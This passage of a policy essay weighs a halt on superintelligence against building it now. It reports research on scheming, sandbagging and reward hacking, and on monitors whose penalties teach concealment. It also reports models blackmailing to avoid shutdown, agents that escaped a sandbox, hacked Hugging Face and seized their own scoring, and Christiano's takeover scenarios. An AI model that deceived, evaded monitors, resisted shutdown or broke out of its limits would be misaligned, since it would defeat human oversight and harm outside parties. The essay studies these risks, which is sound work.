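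Bounded systems could also reduce the benefits lost by a halt. Suppose again that waiting for superintelligence would lose a tenth of its benefit, so that building it now is worthwhile only if the risk of catastrophe is below 10%. If bounded systems could make up half of that loss, waiting would lose only a twentieth, and building now would be worthwhile only if the risk were below 5%. People would still need to monitor these systems, because a program that designs medicines can also design poisons, even without autonomy.

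## What present systems show about the objections

The case for a halt depends most on whether lessons from weak AI systems will apply to the first system able to take over, and nobody can yet test that directly. But the objections about goals, measurable stand-ins and weak overseers describe faults that should also appear in weaker systems, and by late 2026 developers had much experience with all three.

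### Failures that training reduced

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They tried to stop two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, from taking covert actions, meaning deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to a task. For example, a model might answer test questions wrongly on purpose after reading that a high score would prevent its release.

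The researchers gave the models written principles against covert actions and trained them to reason about those principles before acting. On 26 tests not used in the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

A thirtyfold improvement from a fairly simple method is impressive, but the trained models also remarked more often in their written reasoning that they were probably being tested. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased this awareness and more common when they reduced it. So the models may have behaved well partly because they noticed the test. MIRI raised the same problem with its example of a candidate for power who knows you are watching the board game.

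Even if the 0.4% rate is taken at face value, a company that ran a million such tasks a day would have 4,000 covert actions a day. It could tolerate that if people found and corrected the damage, but not if a single covert action could do irreversible damage.

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, described broader progress in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). In early 2025 he was so worried that he wrote a memo to his colleagues. The first models to receive a lot of reinforcement learning cheated on programming tests and lied, and most of them would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. He feared that more of this training would make the behavior worse, but by the end of the year he thought the memo had been too pessimistic.

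Anthropic measures alignment mainly by automated auditing. One AI receives a scenario, such as running a shop on the dark web, and tries to get the model under test to misbehave, and another AI judges the result. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, was much better aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5, from November, was better still. Anthropic also added training data aimed at reducing harmful actions that models take on their own, such as blackmail. Leike wrote that the measured rate of such actions was essentially zero from Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

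Leike also had some evidence that the models' good behaviour wasn't just a response to being tested. Anthropic found that one set of training data was making Opus 4.5 much more likely to notice tests, and removed that data. The finished model noticed tests less often and misbehaved less. If awareness of the tests had been the main reason for its good behaviour, removing the data should have made its behaviour worse. Leike said he couldn't speak for other companies' models.

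These results don't contradict Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect training to improve behaviour that people can see and judge. They count against the view that training is too crude to achieve even that. They also support Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu's expectation that developers would find and correct faults while AI was still too weak to take over.

### Two researchers who agree about present models

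Leike wrote that alignment "increasingly looks solvable", but also that researchers were still working "on easy mode", because people could read and understand what the models produced. Once people can't do that, he expects improving alignment to be like raising a model's score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. He called this the hard problem of alignment and said nobody had solved it. Anthropic spent much of 2025 studying how to supervise hard tasks without a clear right answer, but made little progress and didn't really know why.

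Leike, like the advocates of handing alignment work over to AI, would avoid tackling superintelligence directly. He wants a model that does alignment research as well as his own team and that the team trusts more than itself. He expects researchers to be able to check such a model because alignment is their field.

A commenter on the essay replied that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. Thousands of copies of one model would tend to make the same mistake and miss it in each other's work, a common-cause failure. The commenter added that nobody could check the model's judgement separately, because research depends on judgement at every stage, from organising the code to deciding which results look interesting.

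Evan Hubinger, who also works at Anthropic, similarly wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most present models were pretty well aligned. If he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection and what a typical human would want, he would probably choose Claude. But he thought aligning much stronger systems might still be as hard as the Apollo programme. Developers had so far mostly dealt with faults they could see by reading a record of what the model did, and he considered those faults easy.

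In early 2024 Hubinger had estimated how likely three sources of misalignment were to be catastrophic. His essay of November 2025 reviewed them.

| Source of misalignment | Estimate in early 2024 | Position in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text on a large enough scale | 5–10% | Had not appeared; new estimate 1–5% |
| Rewards bring out a misaligned character that the model can imitate | 10–15% | Had appeared, but in forms that people could easily detect |
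| Rewards for long tasks in the real world create an agent with goals of its own | 20–25% | Had hardly arisen, because companies did little of this training |

Hubinger didn't combine these figures. If the three risks were independent and each stood at the middle of its range, the chance in 2024 that at least one was catastrophic would have been 37%. The good news about the first risk was real, but that risk had worried him least, and lowering it to 3% reduces the total only to 34%.

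The third source worried Hubinger most. An AI that runs a company for years has reasons to gather money and influence, so rewarding it for success could train it to pursue long-term goals. Such an AI would benefit from appearing aligned, because the developers would then leave its goals alone. Once it behaved perfectly during training, the rewards would do nothing to correct its goals, however bad they were. This is the full objection about goals, and according to Hubinger, nobody yet knew whether it was right.

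He also expected misaligned characters to become harder to catch. He thought the blackmailing models drew on villains from fiction about AI, and they wrote down what they were doing. A more capable model could better imitate what it thought a real superintelligence would do, and a misaligned superintelligence would hide its intentions.

Later evidence partly supports this prediction. Booth, in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, reported in November 2026 that models which suspect somebody is watching can be selective about what they write in their reasoning, and can increasingly work without writing it down. Hubinger's own view had not become more hopeful by then. In September he put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one, according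 to Singh (2026), in *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?*

### When a penalty teaches concealment

Developers reward a model for a high score because they hope it will do the task properly. But a model can often score well by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. The obvious remedy is to penalize the model whenever a monitor detects cheating, but this can backfire, as *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) explains.

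Suppose a model cheats on 100 of every 1,000 tasks and a monitor detects 90 of them. Training penalises those 90, which discourages that kind of cheating, but the other ten still earn full reward, so training encourages them. Over time, the monitor might detect no cheating even though the model cheats on 50 tasks. In earlier experiments, models trained against an AI judge also learned to cheat in ways the judge couldn't detect, or to impersonate it.

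Hu and colleagues tried a method that doesn't depend on punishing the model. When the monitor detects cheating, the model still learns from the episode, but only in a separate set of parameters, which the researchers remove after training. In their experiments, this could prevent even kinds of cheating that the monitor couldn't detect, while the model still learned the task. They tested it only on small models with simple monitors.

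According to Booth, researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI, set models mathematical puzzles, gave them a file containing the answers and told them not to open it. Ordinary training, which rewarded correct answers, taught the models to open it almost every time. The researchers then used a probe, a tiny AI trained to recognise the pattern of activity inside a model that goes with a concept such as cheating, and made its signal part of the score. Goodfire says this sharply reduces cheating.

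The models were about 1/300 the size of the leading ones. Goodfire is betting that concepts are easier to read in larger networks, in which case the method would improve with scale. But a probe detects a pattern that stands in for cheating, so a model trained hard against the probe might learn to cheat without producing that pattern, just as models have learned to cheat in ways that monitors miss.

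Christiano and his colleagues' builder-and-breaker game would lead one to expect this, since their repairs also failed in the cases they couldn't cover. Hu and colleagues' result is encouraging because their repair worked on some of those cases. An ordinary experiment could show whether it would work on a leading model, without risking a takeover.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to have no connection to the internet. Agents running on the models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged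 more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

Nobody had told the agents to attack a real company. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, and that stealing the answers was a secondary aim. In Christiano's fuller explanation, reported in El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026), the agents found that cheating was the quickest way to finish their tasks, and that they would lose marks if the evaluators caught them. Learning how the evaluators judged them would help them cheat and avoid being caught. In less than a week, they had effectively taken over parts of OpenAI's internal systems and begun to give themselves high marks.

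The incident is strong evidence for the objection about measurable stand-ins. OpenAI used a score to measure how well its models could hack, and the agents took control of the score. The incident also supports the objection about goals, since the agents pursued high scores in ways their developers clearly didn't intend. But nothing in METR's or Christiano's account suggests that the agents wanted power for its own sake.

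The incident is weaker evidence about overseers. The agents used security holes that OpenAI's staff hadn't spotted, and operated on the internet for days without anyone at the company noticing. But investigators could read the messages afterwards and work out what had happened, so the problem was that people hadn't looked carefully enough, not that they couldn't understand what they saw. Still, a stronger group of agents might not leave the developers time to look afterwards.

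Both sides can say they expected something like this incident, so it gives little reason to prefer either. The agents got around what blocked them, as Yudkowsky and Soares would predict, and OpenAI regained control, as Barnett and colleagues would. The incident does count against the view that AI systems would never work together against their developers' wishes unless told to.

The failure also wasn't a first critical try. OpenAI contained the agents, paused some of its training for two weeks and published a technical report, so people could learn from what happened. It is less clear how much they learned. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in September OpenAI shelved the public release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. The tests caught the fault before release, but OpenAI still had no reliable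 way to prevent a fault that it knew about and had strong reasons to fix.

Other developers had similar trouble. DT Next's *Loss of control* reports that Anthropic reviewed its own records after the attack and found that its models had broken into three outside organisations. Axios, quoted in *Is This the Singularity?*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating "tens of thousands of incidents" that outside evaluators would consider problematic. We can't tell how common such incidents are without knowing how many tasks the models performed. For example, 50,000 incidents in a billion tasks would be a rate of one in 20,000.

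Soares called the Hugging Face attack "GPT's first felony" in DT Next's article. He still considered alignment an engineering problem that people could solve with enough time, but the incident made him more worried about whether they would have it.

### Christiano's Hinton Lectures

In November 2026 Paul Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, three talks in Toronto. He has left his government post, leads ARC again and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he spoke only for himself. The talks and a summary appear in a post by Christiano and Wiblin.

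He said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems with their own goals decide what happens on Earth, as humans do now, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover or soon afterwards. Even if nobody died, he would regard a takeover as the end of humanity's ability to govern itself.

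In the first lecture, Christiano explained how people might end up in conflict with programs they wrote themselves. Developers reward models for good results, which produces models that try to get high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to do so. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Christiano described the available remedies as promising but partial, and none is yet reliable.

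His main example was the Hugging Face incident. He argued that the agents had behaved nearly as they would in an attempted takeover, except that they hadn't come to see humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. He asked what would happen if the same fault appeared in the systems of 2028. Those agents might want people to be distracted, or to rely on equipment the agents had tampered with, so that nobody could interfere. They could take control of one company, spread across the internet, absorb other companies and recruit human allies.

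The second lecture was about whether such an attempt would succeed. Christiano expects progress to speed up greatly in 2027 and 2028 as AI takes over AI research. He thinks this may soon lead to billions of agents that are better than the best humans at almost everything and think much faster. He described the advantages they could have in hacking, politics and persuasion, robots and drones, and new weapons, and explained why shutting them down would be harder than it sounds. The third lecture was about remedies, including openness about risks, shared safety standards, international coordination and slowing down.

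Christiano's best-known estimate is that a takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly as they could and in the easiest way. He hopes the true chance is much lower, because he doesn't expect them to do that, but he thinks the risk remains exceptionally high even with realistic policies. His 2023 estimate of 22% isn't directly comparable, because it wasn't restricted to the fastest development. He also said that nobody has a model that could produce such a number, so any figure is a personal judgement.

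Christiano gave estimates in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as Patel (2026), *We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government*. He put the risk of a takeover in the next year nearer to 10% than 1%, and the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development didn't slow. In Patel's summary, Christiano thinks that fixing reward hacking and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI systems will find the rest of the solution during a period of very rapid progress. Combining several approaches might give much better odds, but not if they all depend on people recognising bad behaviour that an AI could hide.

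The most disputable step is from an incident like July's to a takeover. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), accepts that one could lead to the other but suspects that many people don't believe it. He lists several ways the escalation might stop: the agents could get their high scores and have no further use for control, they could decide that going further was too risky, or people could notice in time to undo the damage. Christiano's argument requires only a fair chance that none of these would happen, since he isn't claiming near-certainty. But the July incident doesn't show how large that chance is, because the agents never got far enough for anyone to find out what would have stopped them.

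Mowshowitz also observed that, except for the timing, Christiano could have described much the same dangers in 2016. This makes Christiano more credible on the mechanism, because he described the problem before there was an example of it. His record on timing is worse. He said in the interview that the most obvious mistake in his past predictions was expecting AI to advance much more slowly than it did.

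Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed less after the lectures, but they still disagreed. Christiano now thinks the danger may be months away, but he still believes that people's actions could make a large difference to it. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, holds a similar view. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports his estimate that the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% with enough political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety.

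### Results that would change people's minds

The dispute about friendly behaviour continued in late November 2026, when Ege Erdil, who co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, debated the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) writes that they agreed on more than he had expected, including that society needs a workable plan for the arrival of very capable AI. But they still disagreed about how well the apparent niceness of present systems predicts how vastly more capable ones would treat people.

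Correctly predicting what models will do might persuade Yudkowsky and Soares, though another year of good behaviour probably would not, for the reasons already given. Hubinger recommends studying model organisms, models that researchers deliberately make misaligned so that they know what is wrong. One team could train several such models on long tasks and give some of them hidden goals. A second team, without knowing which models had hidden goals, would examine the networks and predict what each model would do when it had a convincing chance to seize control of its environment.

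If the second team was nearly always right, and the same method kept working as models became much more capable, MIRI would have to take the method seriously as the beginnings of the theory it says nobody has. If the method needed repairs for every new generation of models, that would support MIRI's argument, because a system that took over would leave no time to make them.

Christiano (2026) describes a mathematical result that would help more directly. In the abstract of an August 2026 talk, *Explaining computational phenomena*, he conjectures that every surprising thing a computation does has a good explanation. He argues that people or machines might be able to find these explanations efficiently, and that doing so for complex behaviour in neural networks would be a major advance in alignment. Developers could then examine why a model behaves well instead of only checking whether it does.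 His work so far is preliminary and deals with simple systems.

Other results should make the optimists more worried. One would be researchers examining the network of a model that had passed every audit and finding that it had been pursuing a different goal. This would undermine Leike's reliance on auditing, and it would be the concealed misalignment that Hubinger said in 2025 nobody had yet seen. Another would be an incident with the features that Christiano says were missing in July, such as agents that set out to weaken their human supervisors. A third would be a remedy like Goodfire's that worked well on small models but failed on large ones.

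None of this would satisfy Yampolskiy, who wants a guarantee that no finite number of experiments can give. It also would not address Nielsen's fear of what people might do with an aligned superintelligence.

The experiment on long tasks is the most urgent, because companies have a commercial reason to start training models on such tasks whether or not anyone has studied the effects. In his 2025 essay, Hubinger thought it was just becoming possible to study the problem on deliberately misaligned models. If researchers do that, they may learn whether long tasks produce hidden goals before companies train their most capable systems this way.

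## Whether a halt is the better choice

A halt could also fail, so serious doubt about alignment isn't enough to justify one. Governments might not enforce it, or researchers might learn little while it lasts. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, supports Sanders and Casar's bill even though he thinks superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Anyone who shares his uncertainty has to compare the chance of success now with the chance after a halt.

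### Building now or building later

The calculations so far assumed that a halt would hold. To drop that assumption, let:

- s be the chance that superintelligence turns out well if developers build it now
- t be the chance that it turns out well if they build it after a halt has run its course
- b be the chance that the halt breaks before then
- r be the chance that it turns out well if somebody builds it after the halt breaks
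- k be the chance that civilisation survives other dangers in the meantime, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics

Waiting is better when k × [(1 − b) × t + b × r] is greater than s.

Suppose s is 0.5, t is 0.8, b is 0.3, r is 0.4 and k is 0.96. These figures are invented, though a 0.1% risk of collapse each year would give roughly that value of k over forty years. The halt has a 0.7 chance of holding, followed by a 0.8 chance of success, which contributes 0.56. It has a 0.3 chance of breaking, followed by a 0.4 chance of success, which contributes 0.12. The sum is 0.68, and multiplying by k gives about 0.65. On these figures, waiting is more likely to succeed than building now, which has a 0.5 chance.

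If the other figures stay the same, the halt remains the better choice as long as its chance of breaking is below about 70%. But if a secretive and careless project broke it, r might be only 0.1, and the halt would be the better choice only if that chance was below about 40%.

### If nobody ever finds a method

Now suppose research never helps, so t stays at 0.5. Waiting gives about 0.45, which is worse than building now. A more reliable halt can't change this, because people would still take the same gamble later, after running extra risks. So an objection that nobody can ever answer is no reason to pause.

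It may still be a reason for a permanent ban, which replaces the later gamble with a world that never has superintelligence. That world scores w, on a scale where a world with an aligned superintelligence scores 1. A permanent ban has more time to break, so b should be higher, say 0.6, with s, r and k unchanged. The ban is then better than building now if w is above about 0.70. Harari, who calls superintelligence unnecessary, might put w close to 1, while someone dying of a disease that a superintelligence could cure might put it close to 0.

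The ban is much easier to defend if the chance of success is very low. With s at 0.05 and r at 0.04, w only has to exceed about 0.07. So the case for a permanent ban depends on how likely disaster is and how good life would be without superintelligence. Yampolskiy's arguments show at most that nobody can guarantee success, which is compatible with a 90% chance of success.

### Counting the people who die while waiting

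The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to start the debate, thinks advocates of a halt overlook the many people who would die during it. About 170,000 people die every day, and an aligned superintelligence might cure the diseases that kill most of them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette because a person who declines to play that game is safe.

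His calculation counts only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Building it immediately with a probability x of killing everybody gives an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 whenever x is below 97%. At a 95% risk, people would still average 70 years. But the result depends heavily on how many years superintelligence would add. If it added only 20 years to each life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

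That compares building now with never building. Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. About 2.5% of people die in each year of waiting, so another year is worthwhile only while it reduces the risk by more than it costs in deaths. The best wait is

(1/d) × ln[p × (m₀ + d) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk at the start and d is the rate at which it falls. The death rates before and after superintelligence are m₀ (1/40) and m₁ (1/1,400). If the number in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to build immediately. With an initial risk of 50%, the formula gives:

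| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait | Risk when the wait ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Waiting isn't worth the deaths that occur in the meantime if research achieves little, and a short wait is enough if it achieves a lot. In the model, never building is the best choice only when the initial risk is extremely high and hardly falls.

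In Bostrom's own model, a long halt can be better than building superintelligence now. If the risk from building it is 50% now and falls by 10% a year, building now gives people an average of 700 more years of life. The best wait, 9.4 years, gives them about 910, and a twenty-year halt gives them about 810.

Some changes to the model favour more caution. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once, so Bostrom also tries a version in which each extra year of life is worth less than the one before, and the best waits become somewhat longer. He points out that treatments for ageing would also make waiting less harmful. If they soon cut deaths from ageing by 90%, a fifty-year wait would do about as much harm as a ten-year wait without them. This adds to the case for bounded systems that do medical research during a halt.

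### Counting future generations

Counting only living people affects the result more than any of these changes. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) instead compares the risk of building superintelligence with the other risks to humanity that build up during a wait. In that comparison, ordinary deaths are no reason to hurry, because they don't threaten humanity's survival.

If the same 50% risk falls by 10% a year, and other dangers have a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year, the best wait is about 38 years. The risk from superintelligence has dropped below 1% by then. If the other dangers were five times as great, the best wait would be about 23 years, and it would be worth accepting a risk of about 4.5%. Binder was surprised by how easily risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

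A halt of several decades can be much too long for the people alive today and about right for humanity as a whole. Bostrom accepts that his paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, doesn't settle which timing would be best all things considered. When he posted it online, he explained that he had planned to analyse future generations too, but left them out to keep the paper from growing longer. In *full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom still considers Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

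Leaving out future people is a serious flaw in a paper about extinction. But governments also give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, and many voters would want to know what a halt would mean for their own parents. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to lose from a delay because they are the least likely to outlive it.

### An early pause or a late one

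Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that roughly matches people in all areas, because they could then study the real system and use it to help with the research. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, then perhaps a year of fast progress, and then several slower years. In many of his scenarios, the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before releasing it widely.

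This plan assumes that developers can safely run the system while they study it, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt. Bostrom also models safety tests, in which a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test 20% of the time. A system that hid its goals until people could no longer stop it would pass every test, so the tests would make developers more confident in a dangerous system.

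Scher and colleagues, who wrote MIRI's draft agreement, want the halt to begin before anyone trains a system that could cause a catastrophe just by running. After that point, governments would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it. An early halt is easier to enforce, but it leaves researchers with only weaker systems to study. Whether an early or a later halt is better depends on whether a system close to superintelligence would reveal its faults or conceal them.

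### How the draft agreement would work

Governments can monitor AI training by counting chips, even though they can't inspect ideas. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and come from a small number of suppliers. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early attempt to design a worldwide moratorium around tracking these chips, and it borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. MIRI's draft treaty is much more detailed.

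The proposal would ban any training run using more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The ban would cover new models somewhat weaker than the leading ones of 2025. For example, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the 10²⁴ limit. People could keep using existing models.

To enforce the limits, intelligence agencies and police would first locate existing chips, using sales records, electricity consumption and tips from whistleblowers. Governments would track new chips from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a leading AI chip of the time, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A hidden cluster of that size could not quickly train a forbidden model. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the cluster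 would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴.

The United States and China could each check the other's compliance independently. Scher and colleagues think if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the agreement elsewhere, another developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Countries that refused to join would face limits on chip imports and then sanctions, and members could eventually disrupt a dangerous project by other means.

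The American bill sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁵ operations. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that companies above the threshold could resume work after the pause if the new department gave them a charter. By contrast, the ban in MIRI's draft would last for the whole halt. Aguirre's ceilings would also cover running AI, limiting how many copies of a dangerous model someone could operate or how fast it could run.

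Arms control offers some precedent for a halt. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt, a Labour member of the House of Lords, cites the nuclear agreement of the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 98% of the world's countries have ratified. He concedes that these treaties are imperfect but argues that they have made the world safer. A ban on superintelligence has less room for imperfection, because a single successful cheat could defeat it completely, while the chemical weapons treaty remains useful even if one country cheats.

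### Why a ceiling wears away

A compute ceiling limits the computation used to train a model, but the danger comes from what the model can do. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, it would fall to a tenth in about 2.1 years. If it fell to a sixth each year, this would take about 1.3 years.

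Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 10²⁵ operations today:

| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Time until it takes 10²⁴ operations | Time until it takes 10²² operations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 3.9 years |

Under MIRI's draft, anyone could train a model using fewer than 10²² operations without telling the authorities. The authorities could lower the threshold every year, but eventually home computers would be powerful enough to train dangerous systems. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

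The draft therefore also restricts research on more efficient training and on other routes to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues recognise that banning research is normally a bad idea. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods.

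This is the weakest part of the agreement, because an idea is much easier to hide than thousands of chips. Progress also sometimes comes in large jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, according to another estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. But researchers usually need large experiments to discover which ideas work, so a halt that prevented those experiments would probably slow efficiency gains well below their recent rate.

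Existing AI models may be a bigger obstacle to a halt than human researchers. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. If those models stayed available during a halt, people could use them for forbidden research. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues warned that AI able to automate much of its own development would require controls on use as well as training. A government that wanted a halt now would probably need those more intrusive controls from the start.

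### Whether anyone could lift it

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for ending the halt. Alignment researchers would need a record of solving problems over several years and an established consensus that their methods worked on superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build superintelligence. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

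Researchers could meet a condition that required good evidence, but never one that required a guarantee, because future experiments might always turn up something new. A consensus requirement can accidentally become a demand for a guarantee. Suppose governments define consensus as the agreement of 90% of qualified scientists. If 15% accept Yampolskiy's view that only a guarantee is good enough, the halt will never end, even if everyone else is satisfied. Governments could avoid this by deciding in advance what evidence would be sufficient and asking scientists only whether they have it.

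Even a halt with a sensible condition for ending might not end. Bostrom compares a society that keeps postponing superintelligence to a swimmer who intends to get into cold water but always decides to wait another minute. The people in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer more delay, and the next generation of leaders may have new reasons to wait. He thinks competition would usually prevent this, but a well-enforced worldwide halt would remove the competition.

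MIRI's reasons for a halt are also in tension with its hopes for one. MIRI argues that lessons from weak systems won't reliably apply to a system able to take over. But during a halt, researchers would have only weak systems to study. If those lessons are as unreliable as MIRI thinks, t may not rise far above s, in which case waiting would lose much of its benefit.

MIRI can answer that researchers would spend the halt developing a theory of how minds work, rather than only running more tests on weak systems. A good theory can apply far beyond the experiments that led to it. But MIRI's researchers spent years on theory without finding what they needed, so a halt that relied on theory would need far more researchers, or better ones.

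### Waiting for cleverer people

Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest genetically engineering a team of exceptionally intelligent people to guide humanity through the transition to superintelligence. But if people should not build a mind cleverer than their own until they know how to align it, the same argument might also rule out engineering cleverer people.

As S.K. argued, one enhanced person couldn't take over alone and would keep most human instincts, so the objections about the first critical try and about goals are weaker here. However, nobody has experience with people far more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived.

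Selecting for measurable stand-ins for the traits we want could still cause problems. A programme that selected embryos for high scores on intelligence tests would not necessarily produce honest people with good judgement. It might even produce less honest people with worse judgement, if genes that raised scores also weakened those traits.

The problem of weaker overseers remains almost in full. Ordinary politicians would have to decide whether to end the halt on the advice of enhanced researchers whose reasoning they couldn't follow. MIRI makes the same objection to alignment proposals written by AI. Enhanced researchers are easier to trust than an AI, though, because they would die in the same catastrophe as everyone else. Several independent teams of them could also check one another more reliably than copies of one AI model could.

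Time is the larger problem. Somebody born in 2030 is unlikely to lead a research field before the late 2050s, so this plan needs a halt of about thirty years unless scientists find a way to enhance adults. A long halt has more opportunities to break. Suppose that a ten-year halt with ordinary researchers would raise the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.65, and a thirty-year halt with enhanced ones would raise it to 0.9. As before, let r be 0.4, and let other dangers pose a 0.1% risk each year. The overall chances of success are:

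| Chance that the halt breaks each year | Ten-year halt | Thirty-year halt |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 5% | 0.54 | 0.49 |

Waiting for the enhanced researchers is worthwhile if the halt is fairly stable. If the halt has a 5% chance of breaking each year, the thirty-year plan is slightly worse than building now, even though it would produce much better researchers.

### Pacing instead of halting

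Employees of AI companies called for "pacing" the frontier in an open letter in July 2026, and Amodei took up the idea in September. He explained that under pacing, companies would keep training and improving their models, but would take long enough over each one to make it safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

Besides the recent acceleration, the Hugging Face incident persuaded Amodei that this was necessary. He worries that in six to twelve months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the internet by infecting computers everywhere, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His plan has three steps:

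1. Every leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can examine training as well as finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI can advance unchecked. Some of this would need government support, because of legal obstacles to such agreements.
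3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone is complying.

Amodei believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it well. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying alignment on them, he writes, was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can misbehave in ways worth studying.

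In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, written for ControlAI, Miotti argues that slowing down would do nothing to remove the threat of extinction. He wants powerful countries to ban superintelligence at home and prevent anyone else from building it. They would back their agreements with credible deterrence and verify them using the West's control over the chip supply. He would not restrict other AI development.

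Miotti's "nothing" is too strong if safety research makes any progress in the extra time. How much pacing helps depends on how fast that research reduces the risk. Starting from a 50% risk, two more years would bring it down to 12.5% if research halved the risk every year, but only to 40.5% if research removed a tenth of the remaining risk every year, and to 49% if it removed a hundredth. Amodei must think a rate close to halving is possible. If the difficult work takes decades, as MIRI expects, Miotti is nearly right.

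Pacing has practical advantages over a halt. Companies have more reason to comply because they can keep selling better products. Pacing can also start before China agrees, and governments don't have to decide when to end it. But someone has to set the pace, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting Amodei or the rest of the industry do it. He points out that Anthropic is ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public, so it might profit from rules that slow everyone down.

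Independent evaluators would reduce this conflict of interest, but they couldn't remove it if companies chose the standard and could ignore the results. Governments could combine pacing with compute ceilings by letting the ceiling rise each year only if evaluators were satisfied. The inspectors who enforced the ceiling could also enforce a complete halt if the evaluators found something alarming.

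### How a halt could make things worse

A critic can accept everything MIRI claims about the danger and still oppose a halt, believing it would put the same technology in worse hands. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could do harm, and several of them could happen together.

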